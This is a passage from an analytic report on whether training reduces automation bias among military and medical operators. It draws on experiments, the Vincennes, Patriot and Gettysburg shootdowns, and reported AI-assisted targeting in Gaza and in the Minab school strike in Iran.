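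Some of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had good advice for every case, which presumably raised its scores. A physician who recognised a bad recommendation and ignored it would still have had to manage without that help. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group with no chatbot.

To measure the effect of the training, the trial would also have needed a group of physicians who didn't take the course. Those physicians might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30. The trial's analysis plan, *Trust or Verify* (2025), is dated about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their measures to fit the results. But the plan was to vary the advice and give every physician the same training.

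*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a more recent exercise with a similar limitation. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic task. Because the lecture was part of the exercise, the students' results cannot isolate its effect.

General courses may still help people benefit more from a machine's correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from language models when they also receive AI training. The same gain would help a military analyst. But if the course mainly makes people more willing to use the tool, they could also follow more of its wrong advice.

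### Training people and machines as a team

Researchers at Arizona State University tested training for teams that include a machine. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to operate a simulated drone and photograph targets on the ground. Each of the 30 teams had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, and a pilot. The participants believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script in another room.

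Ten teams received basic training. Another ten received calibration training, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. The researchers told these teams that the pilot was still in development and prone to malfunctions, and that they would have to be persistent with it. During practice it was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted the teams to send the message again.

The last ten teams received coordination training. Their practice slides encouraged them to share essential information, and the pilot set an example by sending or requesting it after 20 seconds instead of 60. The training did not emphasise the pilot's weaknesses.

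All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions with the same failures. Sometimes the pilot misunderstood messages or used the wrong speed and altitude. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards an enemy location while falsely reporting that it was on course. Other failures, such as a broken communication link or a blank screen, affected the equipment.

Calibration training had the intended effect on one measure of trust. After the fifth mission, teams with this training agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot, and their trust had stayed about the same since the first mission. However, trust scores on a longer questionnaire did not differ significantly, and the teams with calibration training overcame no more of the pilot's failures than those with basic training.

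The teams with coordination training overcame more of those failures than the teams with basic training, although they trusted the pilot less than the calibration teams did. They also photographed targets more efficiently, but training explained only about 1 percent of the variation in efficiency. A defence ministry that chose between the coordination and calibration courses by measuring trust could easily have picked the less effective one.

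The researchers designed coordination training to help with equipment failures, but it made no difference to those. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the teams had practised one routine exchange of information, while equipment failures required them to improvise, for example by sending a message through another team member. A companion paper, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human Autonomy Teaming*, also reports the benefit for failures of the pilot's understanding and calls for more research on how far it extends. It seems to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

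Calibration might matter more for an operator who reviews targets than it did in the drone experiment. Only the AI pilot could control the aircraft in that experiment, so a team that distrusted the pilot had to keep working with it or give up. A target reviewer can refuse a recommendation or ask another analyst. The experiment is therefore better evidence about recovering from a machine's failure than about deciding when to reject its advice.

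### Telling people how reliable the machine is

The simplest way to teach operators about a machine is to give them a figure for how often it is right. Researchers have tested this with combat-identification aids, which help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In one type, a device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If there is no answer, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

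In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands reported that information about an aid's reliability helped people adjust how much they relied on it. Other experiments with similar information have found no such benefit. A short calculation shows what the figure can do. Suppose a soldier has learned that the aid is right two-thirds of the time when it marks someone as hostile, so the odds are 2 to 1. The soldier then sees a uniform that is four times as likely on a friend as on an enemy. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

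(2/1) × (1/4) = 1/2,

or a 33 percent chance that the person is hostile. If the aid were right 95 percent of the time, the odds would be 19 to 4, or about 83 percent. The figure therefore tells the soldier how strong contrary evidence must be to outweigh the machine. It doesn't help the soldier see the uniform.

The figure is also valid only in the conditions where it was measured, as the example of the drone and the school buses showed. An 83 percent chance that someone is hostile leaves about one chance in six of shooting someone who isn't, so a soldier who knows the odds still has to apply the rule on doubt.

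Information of this kind often changes people's threshold more than their sensitivity, as in the earlier experiment on an aid's response bias. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found much the same when they showed people how confident an automated aid was in each recommendation. When the aid's confidence was low, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. They also took longer and felt a heavier workload in these cases. The information had no net effect on performance.

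Jamieson was more optimistic in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. He argued that target-detection technology need not be perfect if soldiers understand its weaknesses, and that designers could focus on communicating how reliable it is. Hollands told the same reporter that soldiers would later use weapons with real automatic target detection in field trials.

Researchers can run experiments under more realistic conditions. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 American military police soldiers fired live ammunition with an M16 rifle that carried an identification aid. The aid was 100 percent reliable in some scenarios and 60 percent in others, and the soldiers wore goggles that darkened their view to different degrees. The experiment did not vary training, but a researcher could use the same set-up to compare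 soldiers who had practised with a faulty aid with soldiers who had only heard a warning.

### Changing the screen or the procedure

A military can also try to reduce wrong approvals by changing what operators see or what they have to do before approving. Skitka's second experiment tested one such change alongside the training. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, and it made no difference. Because the word appeared with right and wrong directives alike, it gave crews no reason to check one more carefully than another.

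*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later medical trial that used a more informative signal. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three of them. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a coloured traffic light and a rating for each recommendation, with the ratings supplied by three AI models from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

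The evidence for the screen is better than the Pakistani trial's evidence for the course, because only half the physicians saw the signals. The traffic light showed them which cases deserved a second look, which neither a general lecture nor the word "Verify" could do. But physicians could also over-trust the traffic light, since several models can share the same mistake.

Showing how an aid reached its recommendation can also help. Tatasciore and colleagues found that a more transparent display made people use the aid more accurately, reach correct decisions faster and feel less burdened. This fits the Israeli finding that more detailed information made officers evaluate AI advice more thoughtfully. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment that combined transparency with feedback meant to calibrate trust. The feedback neither made people use the aid more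 accurately nor added to the benefit of transparency.

These results don't show that design generally works better than training. In Skitka's experiment, an explanation worked and a change to the screen failed, while in the 2025 experiment, feedback failed and transparency helped. What operators learn seems to matter more than whether they learn it from an instructor or a screen. They gain more from learning how to spot a particular mistake than from another reminder to be careful.

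A badly designed screen can also undo good habits. NASA compared flight crews using paper checklists with crews using electronic ones that included automated cues, according to a Modern War Institute article by Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less with each other before deciding. If a new targeting display had this effect, staff could skip the discussion in which someone would have mentioned that a building had become a clinic.

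Procedures can lead people to raise such objections again. An experiment with 156 participants in simulated cyber-intelligence work compared three ways of challenging AI output with a control group. Adversarial questioning, in which people look for reasons the output may be wrong, worked best. It raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. The reported effect of 1.3 standard deviations is much larger than the effect of Skitka's explanation, so it needs replication before a military relies on it. The method also takes time, so an analyst with 20 seconds for each target would have little chance to use it.

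### How long the benefits last and what carries over to combat

These experiments all tested people soon after training. Skitka's students went from instruction and a short practice session to the test. Bahner's students trained with the aid and took the test on the same day, and the Arizona teams finished all five missions in a session of about seven hours. These results can support the idea that training changes behaviour, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a soldier would remember the lesson on a night shift six months later.

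Training also helped people mainly with what they had practised. Trainees who had experienced missed alarms watched for missed alarms, and teams that had practised a routine exchange of information were no better at improvising. None of the researchers trained people on one system and tested them on another. An operator who moves from an air-defence battery to a target-recommendation program may therefore have to learn the new system's failures from scratch.

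The effects of training are probably just as narrow in combat, since soldiers have no obvious reason to generalise better than engineering students. Warnings alone are probably weak there too. They failed to prevent over-reliance in Skitka's experiments, and a warning combined with one staged malfunction produced no measurable benefit for the Arizona teams. The size of any improvement is much less likely to carry over. Professional operators know their equipment better than students using it for the first time, and the danger of killing the wrong person may make them more careful. Fatigue and fear could make them less careful. Hay argues that the Army can't assume civilian findings will hold in battle and should run its own experiments under combat-like stress, for example with sleep-deprived soldiers.

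In combat, operators also lack the reliable check that the students had. The students in Skitka's experiments knew that the gauges were always right, so they could tell whether the aid was wrong by looking at them. An analyst deciding whether a building is still a barracks may have an old photograph, a second-hand report and a database entry, any of which could be wrong. Training can teach the analyst to check all three, but doing so may not settle the question.

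The experiments also measured factual mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or choosing the wrong repair. None of them tested judgments about whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

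## Air-defence accidents and what investigators said about training

Those experiments put nobody at risk, but since the 1980s air-defence crews have supervised machines that can fire real missiles. When crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators have been able to study recordings, witness statements and training records. The best-documented cases are the shootdowns of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet and an American jet in 2003, and another American jet in 2024.

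Three of those four aircraft were on the same side as the crews that hit them. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is an error but usually not a violation, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions exist to protect civilians, not an armed force's own jets. Eliminating friendly fire would therefore not necessarily reduce violations. The accidents still matter for compliance, since a crew that mistakes a friendly fighter for a missile could make the same mistake with an airliner.

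### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

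Later accounts differ about what Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the crew. Citing a 2024 Georgetown University study, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's evidence contradicts that account. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose team analysed the ship's data tapes, and comments from more senior officers. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Identifying them was the crew's job. Aegis did track the airliner accurately, and its data differed from what the captain believed.

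| | What Aegis recorded | What the captain believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude in the last minute or so | Climbing, from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Falling |
| Transponder code | One that any aircraft can use, and no military code | One that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Speed | Almost steady, at 371 to 385 knots | Increasing |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre line | Off the centre line that airliners normally followed |

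The military code came from a separate device for identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder much as the rifle-mounted aids query a soldier's. Its operator had to adjust by hand the distance from which it picked up replies. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but left the distance set near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display in front of the captain.

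The large display could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to read it from smaller screens at their consoles. In the final minute, a petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although the console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at his own screen. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought this last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

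The case is not a good example of too little trust in a machine, although people often cite it as one, as Coco does. The investigators did not find that anyone saw the correct altitude and rejected it. The air-defence officer testified that he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Rogers, too, relied on his operators because he considered them better trained than he was at reading the consoles. The crew also trusted a machine too much when they accepted a single stray reading from the identification device. Telling operators either to trust their equipment more or to trust it less would have corrected only one of these mistakes.

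One officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Two crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, recalled judging the aircraft to be an airliner, and their captain did not consider it a threat. The two ships are hard to compare, though, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it.

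Fogarty concluded that the Vincennes crew was adequately trained. In April the ship had the highest readiness ratings. It then left for the Gulf at short notice, ending one fleet exercise early and missing two others that ships normally completed first. On the way, in the Philippines, the crew practised distinguishing attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. The main exception was the officer coordinating the ship's air defence, who had not finished qualifying for that post. Rogers had moved a more experienced officer to a new position beside him to improve the advice he received. According to Crist, the change removed a check on what the operators reported.

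Two Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit the story they expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. They also had reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged approaching aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week.

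Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement. It is harder to say whether the crew took every feasible precaution. The air-defence officer's own console showed the correct altitude, but he had only 20 to 30 seconds to check it between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Crist gave the officer a private letter of censure, which the secretary of defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

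Fogarty recommended changes to both training and equipment. He wanted the large display to be able to show altitude and the identification device to follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted exercises in which drones or aircraft flew like airliners among simulated attackers, and a study of stress in combat centres. Crist suggested measuring people's performance in battle simulations.

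The Navy later funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which developed both training and displays. In one of its experiments, published in 1999, Entin and Serfaty taught teams to adapt to a rising workload, partly by passing on information before a teammate asked for it. In simulated missions, the teams performed better than they had before the training and better than a control group. The control group makes this stronger evidence for training than an accident can provide. But it is unclear whether this lesson would have saved Flight 655, because the petty officer on the Vincennes was already volunteering information at every opportunity. The information was wrong, and the officers needed to check it.

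### Patriot, 2003

The crews in the Patriot accidents trusted the machine's classification too much. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had operated largely automatically in Iraq and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought such a system suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

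In the first shootdown, the Patriot system misidentified the British aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry blamed a failure of the Tornado's IFF system. The ministry also criticised the American troops' inexperience, their heavy reliance on technology and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

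American commanders then tried to add a human check. In Patriot's automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so they kept the launchers on standby, where they could not fire. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this failed on 2 April. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which searches for its own target in the final stage, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

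The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, considered this unfair because he believed both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes that training. Patriot's culture encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over judgement, and called the weapon "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' course did not cover this. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced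 people to important positions.

According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that the officers controlling Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

These findings are some of the best evidence that training affects how soldiers rely on machines, but in these cases it made them rely on the machine too much. More hours of the same drills might have produced crews that fired at the wrong aircraft faster. A government that reports only how long its operators train, or how many pass, could miss this over-reliance.

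The crews' task was also demanding. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged, nine were missiles and two, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. That is one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 coalition sorties. If the units had still engaged all nine missiles, keeping friendly aircraft to 1 percent of engagements would have required Patriot and its crews together to make only one such mistake in about 450,000 sorties. No exercise is likely to include enough friendly flights to show that a crew meets that standard.

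The Defense Science Board therefore recommended more than training. It wanted the Pentagon to fix the military IFF system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for better links between air-defence systems, because some batteries were poorly connected even to their own battalion. Giving operators more control over Patriot would require new software and displays as well as new training.

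Hawley reports that the Army made some of these changes. It added oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its courses. Instructors now teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Hawley had also come to doubt that anyone could say what "adequately trained" meant for a person supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

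### Patriot and Aegis compared

A 2024 Georgetown study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita described the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human. Both weapons can engage targets automatically, so the contrast suggests that doctrine and training, as well as technology, influence how much operators rely on the system.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, however, because the equipment differs too. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. The designers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been little friendly traffic. A Patriot crew might therefore have fewer chances to correct a mistake than an equally well-trained crew on a ship.

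A bias towards trusting people over machines does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Officers on the Vincennes relied on what people told them, although a screen showed the correct altitude. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its strike group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles. In the early hours of 22 December, its crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed a plane length or two behind the other jet.

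Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation. The ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF system was not working either, and the people on watch did not know this, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

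That ignorance made the missing signal dangerous. Suppose that a working IFF system gets no answer from one friendly aircraft in 50, and never gets one from an enemy missile. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 50. If the system is broken, it gets no answer from any contact, so silence is not evidence either way. An operator trained to treat silence as a sign of a threat can therefore mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile if nobody has reported the fault. Training could teach crews to check the system before relying on it, but someone also has to repair it.

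At least one display correctly showed friendly symbols on a contact that other people had identified as a cruise missile. Air Force Times describes the symbols as the staff's first sign that something was seriously wrong, but the strike group's military lawyer noticed them in the same minute that the Gettysburg began firing. The officer in charge of the group's watch then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

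U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means people speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The evidence for the first is fairly specific, since the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Task & Purpose reports that the group had fewer training opportunities before it deployed than planners had expected. One official told investigators that the group never had time to find out that something did not work and try something else.

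This kind of training differs from a course on how Aegis works, because a crew could know its equipment perfectly and still not know which jets the carrier had launched or who would announce their return. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. When commanders later reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called superiors to object.

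The Navy's summary of the causes omits the broken equipment, which the investigation covers at length. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It had also started 15 training initiatives. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and the Navy relieved him of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency.

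A more recent case may have occurred in March 2026, when Kuwaiti fire reportedly brought down American F-15Es during the war with Iran. The loss alone does not show what the people who fired had seen, how they had trained or whether a machine had classified the aircraft, so it is evidence of another serious error but not of a failure in training.

### How much accident reports can show about training

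More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and some of their crews may have had the same gaps in training as the Gettysburg's without hitting a friendly jet. If 60 percent of all crews had a noticeable gap, and these gaps made no difference to safety, there would still be about a 22 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that the crews in three accidents all had one. To learn whether training mattered, investigators would need to examine crews that faced similar conditions and held fire.

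A lack of training is also easy to find, because almost every crew has missed an exercise or includes someone new to the job. Fogarty judged the Vincennes crew adequately trained, but still listed exercises it had missed and recommended extra training. An armed force may also prefer this explanation to a fault in an expensive weapon. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis until leaks from the investigation put the blame on its operators. The data tapes support much of the criticism of the crew, but the difficulty of reading altitude in the combat centre was a design problem.

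Recordings are especially valuable because witnesses can be sincerely wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Several of the ship's operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's report of a descending aircraft and missed the failure to check its altitude. But the tapes could not show what the captain and the senior air-defence officer had done at their consoles.

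Hawley's criticism of Patriot is more credible because he made it before the accidents, so it is less likely to be a product of hindsight. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning the Army about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But as Hawley acknowledges, specialists can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than the number of errors. His warning supports the view that bad training contributed to the accidents, but it does not show how many of them a better course would have prevented.

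It is even harder to tell whether corrective training works, because it usually comes with other changes. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to fire at. If the Gettysburg's successors avoid a similar accident, the reason could be the 15 training initiatives, the $55 million of repairs or less fighting at sea.

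Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether anything has improved. If they happened at random, once every ten years on average, there would be a 37 percent chance of a decade without one even if nothing had improved. Tests can reveal a problem sooner. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in trials of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not practised.

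## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Investigators of the air-defence accidents could replay data tapes and question the crews. The wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine involve far more attacks, but outsiders know much less about each attack. Governments have confirmed that some AI targeting systems exist and have described them in general terms. Most of the detail comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and armed forces and companies dispute parts of it.

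### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Another system, Lavender, gives people a risk score and recommends individuals as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021, and Israel attacked half of them.

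The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90 percent correct, and the military then allowed wide use of its lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the militants were men.

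That check could catch very few mistakes, because any man Lavender had wrongly marked would have passed it. According to the same investigation, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a person made the decision, but they disagree about how much that person checked. The military's reply doesn't settle this, because analysts can skip a required check.

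Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this correction in a footnote, relying on a single Washington Post report from December 2024. The two explanations are also compatible, because a commander who accepts that a tenth of the names will be wrong has little reason to give reviewers more than 20 seconds for each.

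The confidence threshold determines whose names reach the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people score above 90, and 95 percent of them are fighters. Another 2,000 score between 70 and 90, and 70 percent of them are fighters. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 increases the number of non-fighters on the list from 50 to 650. Reviewers who catch half of these mistakes would miss 25 at the higher threshold and 325 at the lower one. To miss only 25 at the lower threshold, they would have to catch 96 percent. One of the officers told +972 that the number of people marked changed depending on where the military set the threshold, and that a broader definition of a militant added police and civil-defence workers.

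Commanders reportedly also limited how many civilians an attack could kill. The officers said the limit for an attack on a junior militant was 15 or 20 at some points in the war. The military replied that it assesses proportionality separately for each target. If the officers are right, a reviewer who correctly counted 12 civilians in a building had no reason under those limits to stop an attack on a junior militant there.

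Very little is public about how Lavender's users were trained. The officers told +972 that the military treated Lavender's output much as if a person had made the decision, and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind it. The Washington Post reported that after the war began, the military reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained soldiers had attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all.

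Better training might have prevented some of those attacks, because the soldiers seem to have done less than even the looser rule required. But it could not have restored the requirement for a second piece of intelligence or raised the threshold. By the officers' account, the military had measured an error rate of about 10 percent and went ahead anyway, so ignorance does not explain the threshold, and a lecture on automation bias would have taught those commanders little. Whether the law permits attacks on such evidence is a separate dispute, because the rule that people whose status is in doubt count as civilians does not specify a percentage.

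### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven combines more than 150 data inputs for tasks ranging from targeting to command. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports that Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, has called Maven "instrumental" to the American war effort. NDTV reported that a Pentagon official said in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which would make Maven a decision-support system.

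Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Even if the smaller team is just as accurate on average, it has fewer people who might know that a particular building has changed hands.

People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the worst known American error of the Iran war told Bloomberg that staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack, much of that work took several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

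### The school in Minab

One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people. Bloomberg put the number of children killed at at least 123. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

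By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published its findings on the Iran school strike, so the detailed accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials and a UN inquiry. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, according to a July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026). In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials wanted to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

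The American officials consistently describe the data as old. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the compound, and one from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Its procedure for rechecking the target therefore did not correct the error.

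The age of the data is less clear. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier report that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the fence and probably the painted walls, so either the images were older than reported or nobody studied them closely. Newer images would have helped in the first case, and better-trained imagery analysts in the second.

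### Whether AI caused the strike

No published finding establishes that AI caused the attack on the school. The military's database was wrong before anyone loaded the target into Maven, and planners working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. But officials involved in the inquiry list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with the old data, the rush and the loss of staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. They told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was not clear why.

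Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement doesn't contradict the officials. If Maven was never meant to check the age of intelligence, the software could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check that nobody was making. That would be an error of omission, like the students' failure to notice events that their automated aid did not report.

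CNN's sources described a different failure, in which commanders disregarded correct warnings from a computer system. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports them as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that records needed checking again. Two of the sources said the commanders disregarded the alerts for "expediency", according to CNN's text on the website of KEYT, a Californian television station.

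Both accounts could be true of different people. An analyst might have assumed that Maven would catch old records, while a commander elsewhere might have seen warnings in the database and decided there was no time to act on them. But the two accounts have different implications for training.

| Reported failure | What training might have changed |
|---|---|
| Some staff assumed that Maven would flag old data | A short lesson on what Maven did not check could have corrected the assumption |
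| Commanders set aside warnings about old records | Probably little, if they understood the warnings and chose speed |
| An analyst's note never reached the main database | Analysts could have learned how to challenge an entry, but only if a working procedure existed |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Nothing, since planners did not involve the few specialists who remained |

The first row is the best evidence from these wars for the claim about training. A false belief about what a tool does is easy to correct, and correcting it might have led someone to look at a newer image. But none of these accounts describes what Central Command's staff had learned about Maven, so it is unclear whether they had no training, poor training, or good training that they forgot under pressure. Bloomberg's sources also said that users of such tools often form expectations that differ from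 the terms of the contract, and an instructor who had never read the contract could teach the same mistake.

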